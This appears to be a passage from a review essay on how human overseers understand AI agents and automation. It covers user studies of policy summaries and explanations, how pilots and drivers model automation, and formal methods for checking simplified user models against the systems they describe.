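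Some participants inferred a goal that the instructions had ruled out. One concluded that the agent was trying to reach the centre of the screen, despite having read that it responded only to the colour of the tiles. In the HIV task, some people compared the heights of the bars in the graphs and others compared the overall shape, so "the most similar state" meant different states to different people. Neither program used exactly the same features as people did.

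All the groups did worse than a program given the summary built for it, which got 67% to 100% of the same nine questions right. But on the grid, people did better than the programs given the wrong summary, which scored 11% and 22%. The researchers had picked questions that the two programs would answer differently, so these figures are a poor guide to how often people misjudge an agent in ordinary use.

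People can also combine goal inference with learning an agent's usual actions. In *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat* (2023), participants predicted the moves of a virtual agent that had preferences about trees, ground and the participant's own character. Nearly all of them reported those preferences more accurately than chance, but a mixture of the two methods explained their predictions better than goal inference alone. An overseer who can correctly report an agent's preferences will not necessarily use them to predict its actions.

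### Expecting the machine to decide as we would

Both methods start from examples, but readers have expectations before they see any. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people begin by assuming an AI will decide as they would. They then compare its explanation with the one they would have given, and revise their prediction according to how similar the two are.

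Their test used an image classifier and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the classifier's answer. For each of two possible labels, the theory gives:

P(label, given the map) ∝ P(label, before seeing the map) × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

The similarity, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the classifier's map matches the regions that people mark as the reason for that label. λ sets how strongly a poor match counts against a label.

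A hypothetical picture shows a heron beside a boat. Before seeing a map, people think there is an 80% chance that the classifier will answer "heron" and a 20% chance that it will answer "boat". The map highlights the hull. The map's similarity to the region people mark is 0.2 for "heron" and 0.9 for "boat". If λ is 4, seeing the map raises their estimate for "boat" from 20% to about 80%.

Yang and colleagues had 41 people predict a classifier's labels for 89 pictures without maps, and another 46 predict them with maps. Two other groups marked the important regions, which provided the data for the similarities. People without maps expected the correct label in 73% of cases, but the classifier gave it in only 34% (30 of the 89 pictures). The maps improved predictions by about 14 percentage points on pictures the classifier had got wrong, and slightly worsened them on pictures it had got right.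 On 33 of the 89 pictures, people predicted less accurately with the map than without it.

The theory's predictions matched these rises and falls closely, correlating at 0.86 with people's predictions across the pictures. It also did better than versions that ignored the map, compared it pixel by pixel, or dropped the rule that a closer match always counts for more. This is good evidence for the second half of the theory, which covers revision.

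The evidence for the first half is weaker. Yang and colleagues measured people's starting expectations and put them into the formula, so the formula does not explain them. People also found the pictures easy and usually got them right, so they would have made the same predictions whether they assumed the AI sees what they see or assumed it is usually right.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, used a task that separates these two beliefs. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and the people 67%, but the problems people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the ones they found easy. The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers expected it to do worse as the problems got harder for humans, with a slope about half as steep as for participants predicting another human. Someone who only thought ChatGPT was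 good at mathematics would have expected it to do equally well on easy and hard problems. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

This habit persisted despite repeated feedback. In another experiment, participants assigned 60 problems one by one to either a human or the AI and saw the result each time. Humans solved 78% of the easy type and 23% of the hard type, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard type. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when the same system appeared as a neutral "black box". Using the AI throughout caused only about one extra failure in 20 problems, so participants had little reason to notice the mistake.

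An overseer could fill the gaps in a policy summary in the same way. The warehouse graph contains nothing about closed doors. Few people would drive a loaded cart into one, so a reader may well assume that the robot waits or goes around, and then remember this as something learned from the graph. This is a conjecture, because these experiments involved classifiers and chatbots, but people probably project their own common sense onto agents too.

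### From one answer to the next

A user's summary of a language model is often just the few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of what people conclude from a single answer. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic.

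Most randomly chosen pairs of questions produced no revision. For example, a right answer about a television comedy would hardly change anyone's view of a model's arithmetic. When people did generalise, they were fairly predictable, and a small language model trained on the survey could predict which pairs would change their minds. It also predicted more revisions after a wrong answer than after a right one. Dreyfuss and Raux explain the pattern by supposing that people treat a model as they would a student. We expect someone good at mathematics to be good at physics, but draw no conclusion about their knowledge of literature.

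The models often did not meet these expectations. Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which position each player held in a football match, then failed on an almost identical question about another match. Vafa and colleagues point out that a more capable model can therefore perform worse on the tasks people choose to give it. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users may correctly limit the first to arithmetic but be impressed enough by the second to use it for all kinds of mathematics.

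Vafa and colleagues' measurements gave this some support. They scored eight models on how well people's estimated beliefs matched the models' actual answers. GPT-4 scored highest for a user willing to delegate at 50% confidence and lowest for a user who demanded 99%. The differences at 99% were small, with GPT-4 at 0.379 and the best model at 0.392, and the beliefs came from the program that imitated the survey respondents. All eight models and their ranking are now out of date. The researchers also expected people's generalisations to change as people learned more about language models, so the survey is best read as a record of how people generalised in 2024.

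### What drops out with experience

People who work with a system for months see much more of what it does, but they still think of it in simplified terms. Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, studied this among pilots of the Boeing 737, whose autopilot has "modes" for tasks such as holding an altitude or climbing to a new one. He listed 44 rules by which four of the modes switch on and off. The operations manual was incomplete and in places wrong, so he also had to question instructors and a maintenance engineer.

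Under one rule, the autopilot holds the present altitude if the pilot presses a switch and the aircraft is not following the glide slope, the radio beam that leads down to the runway. Pilots press this switch several times on a normal flight, but almost never while on the glide slope. In time, some of them remember only that pressing the switch holds the altitude. When a controller asks them to level off during the final approach, they press it repeatedly without effect.

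Javaux distinguishes between how often a rule comes into play and how often each of its conditions holds when it does. Pilots may forget a rare rule entirely. If a rule is common but one of its conditions almost always holds, they remember the rule but forget that condition. Topin and Veloso's formula drops a nearly constant feature from a policy graph for much the same reason. Even a pilot who had read a perfect graph could forget such a feature through flying experience alone, and be left with the same imperfect graph.

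Training can leave a similar gap. Pilots usually practise abandoning a take-off at high speed, where pulling the thrust levers back to idle also disconnects the automatic throttle. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle stays connected and moves the levers forward again as soon as the pilot lets go, so the action that worked in training fails.

Javaux's frequencies were instructors' estimates, and he mostly explained errors that other researchers had already reported. But in several cases he predicted an error first, and the instructors then confirmed it. He calls the results preliminary.

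Better-controlled evidence comes from drivers. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, examined adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance from the car in front but cannot handle every situation. In a simulator, 51 people drove the same 56 kilometres of motorway three times over six weeks. A third had read a correct description of the system, a third one that omitted its problems, and a third one that added problems that never occurred.

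The three groups' mental models converged on the correct description as they drove. To measure whether drivers anticipated problems, Beggiato gave them a secondary visual task and recorded when they neglected it. Correctly informed drivers neglected it as potential problems approached, while drivers given the overly positive description did so only after a problem had surprised them once. Trust in the system kept falling over the three drives among drivers given the overly positive description, but rose steadily among correctly informed drivers, even though they met exactly the same problems.

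The problems that faded from drivers' minds were imaginary, but real limitations can fade too. In a second study, 15 people read the owner's manual of a real car and then drove it ten times on the same route. The limitations described in the manual tended to fade from their minds if they never encountered them. Drivers cannot tell from driving alone whether a limitation does not exist or has not come up yet. Beggiato recommends that cars occasionally remind drivers of limitations they have not encountered.

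The first description still matters. The AAA Foundation's *The Impact of Drivers' Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* reports a simulator study of 78 experienced drivers. A modest amount of information about the functions and limits of adaptive cruise control produced large differences in their mental models and then in their performance.

### Rules that swallow their exceptions

People also simplify by looking for one rule that covers many cases. *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization*, a review of the psychology, lists the use of abstract rules as one of three ways people generalise, along with simple rules and similarity to earlier cases, and studies all three through their failures. Looking for a general rule helps when there are many rules to remember. Javaux estimates that a 737 pilot has to remember well over a hundred rules about modes, and some of them can be combined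 into one. For example, enough force on the control column overrides any of the four modes he analysed.

Another shortcut holds only in some modes. In the take-off mode and two of the modes for climbing and descending, the autopilot automatically switches to a mode that levels the aircraft off as it nears its target altitude. Pilots expect the same in the go-around mode, which takes the aircraft back up after an abandoned landing and closely resembles the take-off mode. But in the go-around mode, the autopilot makes this switch only if the target altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the climb began and the tail is trimmed within certain limits.

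Both conditions hold on most go-arounds, and go-arounds are rare, so a pilot may fly for years without encountering the exception. A pilot who relies on the general rule also has no reason to check that the switch has taken place. If either condition fails, the aircraft climbs past its assigned altitude.

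## What user studies found about prediction and confidence

An overseer needs to predict what an agent will do in situations that a summary of the agent leaves out, and to know how much to trust that prediction. Researchers have rarely tested both together. One small experiment tested prediction in an unfamiliar place, and two of its three groups did much worse than they would have by guessing.

### The same agent in another room

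In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a goal in a small grid world with four connected rooms. In the main task, the agent started in the top-left room throughout training. It usually reached the goal from there but usually failed when it started in a different room.

Each participant watched ten videos of the agent and then answered ten questions. One group saw randomly chosen runs. A second group saw runs containing "critical" states, meaning those where the policy was most certain of its action. All these runs began in the top-left room, and none passed through the room used in the test. The third group saw runs in which a separate program first steered the agent to a random reachable place and then let it continue on its own.

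In the first task, participants saw the agent in the test room and had to pick which of three videos showed what it actually did next. One false video came from a policy that always reached the goal, and the other from a policy that failed in a visibly different way. In the second task, other participants judged whether an agent would succeed or fail from a given position.

| Videos shown | Picked the real continuation | People | Judged success or failure correctly | People |
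|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% | 10 | 63% | 19 |
| Runs with critical states | 15% | 10 | 64% | 17 |
| Runs from unfamiliar places | 36% | 10 | 69% | 21 |
| Guessing | 33% | | 50% | |

People who have learned nothing and guess will still be right a third of the time. To score 4%, they must largely agree on wrong answers, and the video of a successful agent gives them an obvious one to agree on. Someone who has watched the agent reach its goal ten times will probably expect it to do so again. Suppose a share q of the answers come from people who expect success and pick that video, while the rest are guesses. The expected score is then:

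score = (1 − q) / 3

A score of 4% corresponds to a q of about 88%, and a score of 15% to about 56%.

This explanation is a conjecture, because Frost and colleagues do not report which false video people chose. It fits their remark that many participants seemed to assume that an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. The experiment cannot establish their claim that the videos "actively misled" the first two groups, because no group answered without seeing any videos. People may already expect any trained agent to succeed, in which case the videos failed to correct a false belief but did not create it.

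The third group had seen the agent in rooms like the one in the test, and it did significantly better, in the statistical sense, than the other two groups. But it scored only 36%, while a viewer who knew only that the agent fails in such rooms could have scored 50% by ruling out the successful video and guessing between the remaining two. The group seems to have lost the false expectation without learning to recognise how the agent fails. With ten people in a group, one person can move the average by up to ten percentage points, so the 36% is a rough estimate.

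The method also helps by getting overseers used to unfamiliar situations. It can show them only places the agent can reach in the training environment, and someone has to steer the agent there. The researchers could write a perfect steering program by hand because the grid was small.

The higher scores in the second task may reflect little more than knowledge of one room. The researchers used two agents, one that succeeded only from the top-left room and one that succeeded only from the bottom-right. They showed viewers videos from the top-left room and asked about all four rooms. If the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, a viewer who learned what happens in the top-left room and guessed at random between success and failure for the other three would score 62.5%, almost exactly what the first two groups scored. A viewer who answered "fail" every time would score 75%, higher than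 all three groups. The differences between the groups were not significant.

### Which clips people see

The choice of clips also matters when the test stays within familiar conditions. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) compared 11 ways of choosing clips, using three agents trained to play Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a busy road and then a river. One agent played well. Another could see cars from farther away, so it crossed cautiously and spent a long time on the road. The third had learned to avoid the water, so it never crossed the river and was usually killed by a car.

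Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds each. Some showed the moments the agent valued most or least, others the moments when it was most or least certain what to do, and others the states it visited often or rarely. Several mixed two opposite kinds. Each participant saw all three agents summarized by six of the 11 methods, and believed they were watching different human players each time. They then answered questions about where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The analysis included 77 people.

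For two of the agents, the method of choosing clips accounted for 32% to 40% of the variation in people's ratings of whether the agent could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. For the agent that avoided water, it accounted for only 7%.

People who watched genuine recordings of an agent could still form badly mistaken beliefs about it. Sequeira and Gervasio measured the distance between people's beliefs and the agents' records on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. For beliefs about where the cautious agent spent its time, the distance was 0.04 after clips of uncertain moments and 0.77 after clips of rarely visited states.

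No summary method was best for every question. A mixture of frequent and rare states was among the most accurate summaries for showing where each of the three agents needed practice, but it did much worse than clips of uncertain moments at showing where the cautious agent spent its time. The researchers warn that showing only good or only bad moments can give people false expectations. A designer can avoid that mistake but still has to guess what the overseer will want to know.

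### When confidence is a poor guide

A wrong prediction does less harm if the person who makes it is unsure and checks. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to pursue four different goals in the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation of an agent's behaviour. They had to say which goal the agent was pursuing and rate their confidence in each answer.

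The 100 participants answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation:

- a video of what the agent had done from a similar position during training
- a text and chart of the rewards the agent expected over its next 40 steps
- a sentence naming the agent's next action
- a saliency map of the screen, marking what most influenced that action

The table groups the five confidence ratings into three. Guessing would give 25%.

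| Explanation | Correct overall | Correct when unconfident | Correct when neutral | Correct when confident | Share of answers given confidently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar position | 53.0% | 38% | 49% | 57% | 68% |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 35% | 33% | 37% | 45% |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 33% | 29% | 28% | 55% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 18% | 25% | 24% | 47% |

Confidence was informative only with the video, but 43% of the confident answers there were still wrong. With the sentence about the next action, people were confident in more than half of their answers, and those answers were scarcely better than guesses. It is safer to conclude that confidence was uninformative for this explanation. Towers and colleagues report that accuracy fell as confidence rose, but the fall was small and only 51 of the 400 answers were unconfident. Across all four explanations,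 people were confident in 54% of their answers, and 38% of those confident answers were right.

Overall accuracy can also hide consistent mistakes. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, people mistook the agent that was trying to lose a life for one that was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that a saliency map helps only if people and the network agree on which parts of the screen matter for a given goal. High scores can mislead too. When shown expected rewards, people identified the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but it was the only agent with negative rewards, so they only needed to notice a minus sign. Their accuracy with this explanation was close to chance for the other three goals.

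The researchers acknowledge that several participants in the study found the task or the explanations confusing, and that there were no attention checks during the questions. Confused participants might have guessed, which would explain the low accuracy but not their confidence.

### Confidence in things the explanation leaves open

Over-reading is hard to detect with ordinary prediction questions because a wrong answer may have many causes. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested for it directly. They showed 200 participants explanations of simple models that classify people as at high or low risk of a disease. The models were small enough for the explanations to be exactly right, so inaccurate explanations could not have caused participants' mistakes.

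Each explanation came with two statements, which participants could mark "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, a bar chart of feature importance shows how heavily a model relies on each measurement, such as glucose or body mass index, so a reader can tell which matters most. The chart does not show whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk, so "cannot infer" is the right answer to a statement about that.

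| Explanation | Correct on the statement it settles |
|---|---|
| Map of how two measurements change the prediction | 85% |
| Bar chart of feature importance | 68% |
| Smallest change that would alter the result | 53% |
| The whole model, as a tree or an equation | 50% |

People did worse on the statements that the explanations did not give enough information to judge. The explanation that gave the smallest change had the best result, 39%, and the other three had significantly lower results. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements each person saw, but people chose it only 1.875 times on average. This means they gave a definite answer to at least 53% of the statements where "cannot infer" was correct.

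The two explanations that people understood best, the map and the bar chart, were also among those they over-interpreted most. People who did well on the statements that the explanations settled did no better than others on those the explanations left open.

When an explanation settled whether a statement was true, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not. This held for all four explanations. When an explanation left the question open, people who misread it were more confident than those who recognised its limits, though this difference was statistically significant only for the bar chart and the whole model.

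Part of this reversal may come from the answer options. Someone who is unsure may choose "cannot infer" to mean "I don't know", and will then be marked correct with low confidence. Xuan and colleagues checked whether unconfident people chose the option more often, and found only a small difference, 1.95 times against the average of 1.875. The result is therefore probably not due to a few unconfident participants, but people may still have chosen "cannot infer" for the particular statements they felt unsure about. Even so, many people were quite sure of conclusions they could not have drawn from the explanation.

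These participants were reading about classifiers, which make one decision at a time. People can also read too much into a policy graph. For example, the warehouse robot's graph shows how often the robot reaches the dock but not which features of the building make that possible. The experiment did not test whether people do this with policy graphs as often or as confidently.

### Better descriptions and worse predictions

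Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) found in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* that giving people a fuller account of an agent, which seems a natural fix for over-reading, can improve what they say about the agent but make some of their predictions worse.

In one study, 124 people without training in AI watched an agent play a simple strategy game in a laboratory. At each of 14 decision points, the agent's tank had to attack one of several objects on a map. Participants predicted the target and then saw what the agent did. One group got no explanation. A second group saw saliency maps, a third saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected from each possible attack, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars. The explanations came after each prediction, so people had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions to a new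 one.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its choices, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of things the agent did. The group given both explanations scored significantly higher than the group given none. But at three decision points, the group given both made the worst predictions of the four groups, and the group given none made the best.

Participants' comments suggest a reason. At one of these points, a person with no explanation correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy object with the lowest health. A person with both explanations tried to consider the agent's health, then whether each object was a friend or an enemy, then which enemies were healthiest, and predicted the wrong target. The group with both explanations also felt the greatest time pressure.

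The reward bars helped in other situations. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless a tank was the only enemy left, which surprised most people because they expected it to defend its allies. At all three decision points with an enemy tank, the two groups that had seen reward bars predicted its choices better than the other two groups. At two other decision points, no group did better than guessing. Anderson and colleagues point out that averaging over all the decisions would have cancelled out these differences.

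The agent and the game stayed the same throughout. An overseer's ability to describe an agent well is therefore weak evidence that they can predict its next move, even in familiar situations. The researchers left out a question about confidence for lack of time, so we don't know whether the people with the fullest explanation also felt most confident.

### Summaries that helped

Other experiments found clear benefits. The one most relevant to policy graphs is in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026), which summarises the behaviour of teams of robots. Each robot has its own policy and sees only its immediate surroundings, so no single policy describes the whole team.

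Their summary is a diagram in which each node names a task and the robots that complete it. An arrow from one task to another means the first comes before the second, and two tasks with no path between them may happen in either order. For comparison, the researchers drew a separate policy graph for each robot and placed the graphs side by side.

Twenty people answered six questions with the new diagrams and six with the separate graphs, in an order that varied. The questions were about whether certain robots could complete a task, which robots were most likely to, and whether one task must always come before another. People got an average of 4.25 right with the diagrams and 3.1 with the graphs. This difference is statistically significant, and almost as large as the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores. People did not take noticeably longer with the diagrams.

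This is good evidence that the form of a summary matters. Readers of separate graphs have to compare them to infer whether two robots work together. The highlighted parts of those graphs can also mislead, because each robot's most likely sequence of tasks may not belong to the team's most likely plan. But the new display had other advantages besides the diagram, including a table of who does what and a written list of ordering rules, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these features.

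The questions also tested how well people read the summaries, which is different from how well the summaries predict the robots. Participants saw the three most frequent plans from 100 simulated runs. In Boggess and colleagues' largest search and rescue simulation, with nine robots and seven tasks, all 100 runs produced different diagrams, so three diagrams would cover only three runs. A reader could understand all three and still be wrong about whether one task "always" comes before another.

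In a second experiment, 21 people used written explanations of when robots do a task, why they don't do it, and what they do next. The new explanations included uncertain conditions, marked with "may", while the comparison explanations listed only conditions that were certain. People answered more of all three kinds of question correctly with the new explanations. For the "why not" questions, they read an explanation of a failure on one map and then made a prediction about a second map, which is closer to an overseer's task than reading a diagram is.

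### Prose written by a language model

Overseers increasingly read explanations of an agent's behaviour that a language model has written. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested a way to keep these explanations close to what the agent does. They first fitted a decision tree to the agent's recorded states and actions. For a given state, they then extracted the series of yes-or-no tests that led the tree to its action, and a language model turned those tests into a short explanation.

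The tree matters because a language model that has only the raw record tends to describe the behaviour it expects. In a simulated rescue mission, an engineer robot could either clear rubble as soon as it found some or explore every room first. The researchers picked moments at which both strategies led to the same action. When the robot was exploring first and GPT-4 had only the recorded states and actions, it identified the strategy correctly in none of 20 cases. It assumed that the robot was there to rescue people. With the tests from the tree, it was right in 90% of cases. Without them, GPT-4 had filled in missing information with an assumption, much as a human reader might, and people reading its explanation would have had no sign that anything was missing.

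In the user study, 29 people watched part of a mission, predicted the robot's next action, read an explanation and predicted again. Prose based on the tree multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 4 compared with no explanation. Someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right about 80% of the time. People did about as well with this prose as with explanations written by a human expert, though a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference.

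The odds of a correct prediction were about 14 times higher with prose based on the tree than with prose based on the raw record, and 18 times higher than with the tree's tests written out mechanically. They were only 4 times higher than with no explanation, so if the ratios are comparable, people predicted less accurately with either of the two weaker kinds of explanation than with none. These differences also make it unlikely that people improved just by having a second try, because everyone had one.

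Zhang and colleagues asked participants to mark anything in the explanations that was false or illogical. The passages people marked were not significantly related to the content the language model had invented, and the researchers conclude that people cannot reliably detect invented content. However, the estimate is very imprecise. Based on the published standard error, the odds that people flagged an explanation with invented content could be anywhere from a quarter of the odds for one without it to ten times those odds. The study therefore gives no evidence that readers notice invented content, but it doesn't rule out that they often do.

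Invented content did not significantly reduce prediction accuracy either. A false detail may be harmless if it has no bearing on the robot's next action, but it could matter a great deal in a situation where the action depends on it. The participants never had to predict the robot's action in such a situation.

### Why satisfaction ratings do not settle the matter

Asking people whether an explanation is clear and useful is much easier than testing their predictions, and developers of new methods often report the answers. A recent example is *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), which explains an agent's play in a strategy game with graphs of causes and effects. An arrow might show, for example, that building more barracks leads to more soldiers of a certain type. One kind of graph covers the agent's play as a whole, and another covers a single moment.

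Eight experienced players of strategy games rated the graphs from 1 to 5.

| Quality rated | Graph of overall play | Graph of a single moment |
|---|---|---|
| Helps understanding | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| Satisfying | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Sufficient | 3.75 | 4.38 |
| Confident that the agent will act as explained | not asked | 4.38 |
| Makes the agent's next moves predictable | not asked | 4.00 |
| Consistent with the agent's strategy | not asked | 4.75 |

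These are high ratings from people who know such games well. The experts also answered prediction questions, getting all eight right with the graphs and four of eight when they instead had earlier game states and a list of influential features. Assuming the answers are independent, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about one time in 13. The researchers describe the study as exploratory and too small for quantitative comparisons. One question was which allied unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy soldiers, and answering it with a graph took little more than reading an arrow.

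The ratings don't measure how well the graphs would work in new conditions. The researchers describe the graphs as faithful to the agent's behaviour over the recorded games, all of which were against the same program. The 4.75 rating for consistency came from experts who had no chance to see the agent face a different opponent. In a test on a smaller version of the game, the method predicted 86% of the agent's actions correctly, so about one prediction in seven was wrong even in known conditions.

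A reader can also find a graph convincing even when it is not well supported. One expert was puzzled by two arrows showing that heavy soldiers reduced the number of ranged soldiers and that ranged soldiers reduced the number of heavy ones. After the experimenter explained that this was a trade-off in what to build, the expert accepted it as clear and valid. When the researchers built an example of the overall graph using a stricter standard of evidence, the same two arrows disappeared.

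In other studies that collected both ratings and test scores, the two often didn't match. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, people rated their understanding at 3.56 out of 5 with the video and 3.50 with the sentence about the next action, although they were right nearly twice as often with the video. The chart of expected rewards came second in accuracy and last in all three ratings. In the robot team study, participants answered more questions correctly with the new diagrams. They learned their scores before rating the summaries, but still rated the two kinds about equally on six of seven qualities.

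In the rescue mission, participants' preferences were also a poor guide to which explanations improved their predictions. They showed no significant preference between prose based on the tree and prose based on the raw record, even though the tree-based prose led to far better predictions. They preferred the human expert's explanations to the tree-based prose, although the two led to similar predictions. In interviews, some participants admitted that an explanation did not fit the robot's strategy but liked it anyway because it could have been true of another robot.

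Ratings measure whether people will accept an explanation, not whether it will lead them to the right prediction. They are still useful, because people probably won't read an explanation they find baffling or tedious, and no laboratory test of predictions would reveal that.

### The combination nobody tested

To test directly whether summaries leave overseers confident and wrong in new conditions, researchers would need to explain an agent to people, ask them about situations outside the known conditions, and record how sure they are of each answer. The table compares the eight studies on these points.

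| Study | People | Was the explained system an agent? | Was the test outside the known conditions? | Was confidence measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost and colleagues | 10 to 21 per group | Yes | Yes, for the groups that saw random or critical runs | No |
| Towers and colleagues | 100 | Yes | No | Yes, for each answer |
| Xuan and colleagues | 200 | No, a classifier | No, but half the statements went beyond the explanation | Yes, for each answer |
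| Anderson and colleagues | 124 | Yes | No | No |
| Sequeira and Gervasio | 77 | Yes | No | Yes, for each set of videos |
| Boggess and colleagues | 20 and 21 | Yes, a team | No | No |
| Zhang, Guo and colleagues | 29 | Yes | No | No |
| Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller | 8 | Yes | No | Only as a general rating at the end |

None of the eight studies meets all three conditions. The experiment with the four rooms comes closest, but it didn't ask participants how confident they were. Its result therefore doesn't show whether those who picked the wrong video were sure that the agent would succeed or had only a faint hunch. An overseer who was sure would send the agent into the new room unsupervised, while one with only a hunch would watch it and soon see it fail.

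The studies that measured confidence make the first kind plausible, since people were often sure of wrong answers about agents in familiar conditions and about classifiers whose explanations did not determine the answer. But confidence could fall when people can see that conditions have changed, as when they watch an agent start in an unfamiliar room. The readers of a bar chart had no such visible reason for doubt. Repeating the experiment with larger groups, a confidence question and a group that sees no videos would show whether seeing the change lowers people's confidence.

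## Checking a simplified model against the system it describes

Engineers who have a complete description of a machine can check a simplified account of it in every situation the machine can reach, before anyone relies on it, while a user study can test only the situations its designers think to ask about. The computer scientist Michael Heymann and NASA's Asaf Degani developed such a check for cockpit automation, where pilots keep track of what an autopilot is doing using a few displayed modes and a manual. The check goes back to *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000). *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* (Heymann and Degani) added a way to construct accounts that pass it.

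### Running two diagrams together

The test uses two diagrams. One shows every state of the machine and every event that moves it from one state to another. The smaller one, called the user model, shows what the user learns from the manual and training. Engineers also have to specify which events the user can see and what the user's task is. They define the task by sorting the machine's states into groups that the user must always be able to tell apart.

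Suppose the warehouse robot has three buttons and five states.

| State | "Start" leads to | "Charge" leads to | "Stop" leads to | Automatic change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, battery good | Driving | Fast charging | | Battery runs low while parked |
| Parked, battery low | Fast charging | Fast charging | | |
| Driving | | | Parked, battery good | Robot chimes and goes to fast charging |
| Fast charging | | | Parked, battery good | Charger slows down |
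| Slow charging | | | Parked, battery good | |

The robot gives no sign when its battery runs low or when the charger slows down. The supervisor's manual lists only three states: parked, driving and charging. According to the manual, "start" makes a parked robot drive, "charge" makes it charge, and "stop" parks it again. The supervisor must know which state the robot is in and which state each button will lead to.

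To run the test, a program starts both diagrams at "parked" and follows every possible sequence of events, noting which pairs of machine state and user state occur together. There are 15 conceivable pairs, and seven of them can occur. The program looks for two kinds of fault among them:

- **Error state:** the user believes the machine is in the wrong group. Suppose the battery runs low while the robot is parked, and the supervisor presses "start". She now believes the robot is driving, but it is charging.
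- **Blocking state:** the machine can produce a visible event that the user model does not include. While the robot is driving, it can chime and leave for the charger, and the manual doesn't mention a chime.

If the battery were low on one start in 500, the manual would be right about the "start" button 99.8% of the time. The test would still find the fault, because it checks whether a pair can occur, regardless of how often it does.

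### Merging states the task never separates

Heymann and Degani also reverse the procedure, starting with the full machine and merging states for as long as the user can still do the task. Two states can merge if they belong to the same group and no sequence of events possible from both leads to different groups.

A program can find these states by elimination. The robot's five states form ten pairs. Eight combine states from different groups, so the program rules them out immediately. It then rules out any remaining pair if an event shared by both states would lead to a pair it has already ruled out, and repeats this step until nothing changes.

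The first step leaves only two pairs of states to check. The two parked states cannot merge, because "start" leads to driving from one and charging from the other. The two charging states can merge, because "stop" leads from both to the same parked state. The resulting manual has four states: parked with a good battery, parked with a low battery, driving, and charging.

The reduced diagram also shows what the robot has to display. The supervisor needs a low-battery light because that event now changes the manual's state. She does not need to know when the charger slows down, which leaves the state unchanged. Whether a summary is correct depends on the task, however. If she also had to estimate when the robot will be ready, the two charging states might belong to different groups, and she would need all five states.

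Heymann and Degani apply the procedure to a vehicle transmission with eight internal states and three speeds. A user model with one state per speed fails, because pushing the lever up from low speed can lead to either medium or high. Splitting low speed into two states also fails, because after one automatic shift and a push of the lever, the user expects high speed and gets medium. The procedure produces a model with five states, three of them for low speed.

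A more abstract machine can be reduced from nine states to five. Two of the original states each belong to two merged groups, which would be hard to explain in a manual. Heymann and Degani acknowledge that their results are not necessarily intuitive. Some machines have several smallest models, and a designer can choose the one that people find easiest. But the test does not measure whether anyone will understand or remember the model.

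### Which buttons work

*A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction* (Combéfis and Pecheur, 2009) starts from a different requirement, called full control. The user must always know exactly which commands are available. The user must also be prepared for every visible automatic event that could happen, but may expect some that cannot happen.

Their method relies on bisimulation, a standard idea in computer science that treats two states as equivalent if the same events are possible in both and lead to equivalent states. Combéfis and Pecheur relax this for automatic events. Equivalent states must still accept the same commands, but an automatic event may be possible in only one of them, because the user has no control over such events. If the event is possible in both, it must lead to equivalent states. Merging all equivalent states then gives the smallest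 user model that allows full control.

This rule is stricter than Heymann and Degani's in one respect. Their rule compares only the events that two states share, so it can merge a state where a button works with one where it doesn't.

Without a stated task, however, a method that requires only full control can merge too many states. Whether the robot is driving or charging, it accepts only "stop", and the button has the same result. The basic method would therefore merge driving with charging, then merge the two parked states, leaving a manual with two states. A supervisor could press the right buttons with this manual and still not know whether the robot was moving. Combéfis and Pecheur deal with this by adding operating modes, which mark the states that a user needs to distinguish.

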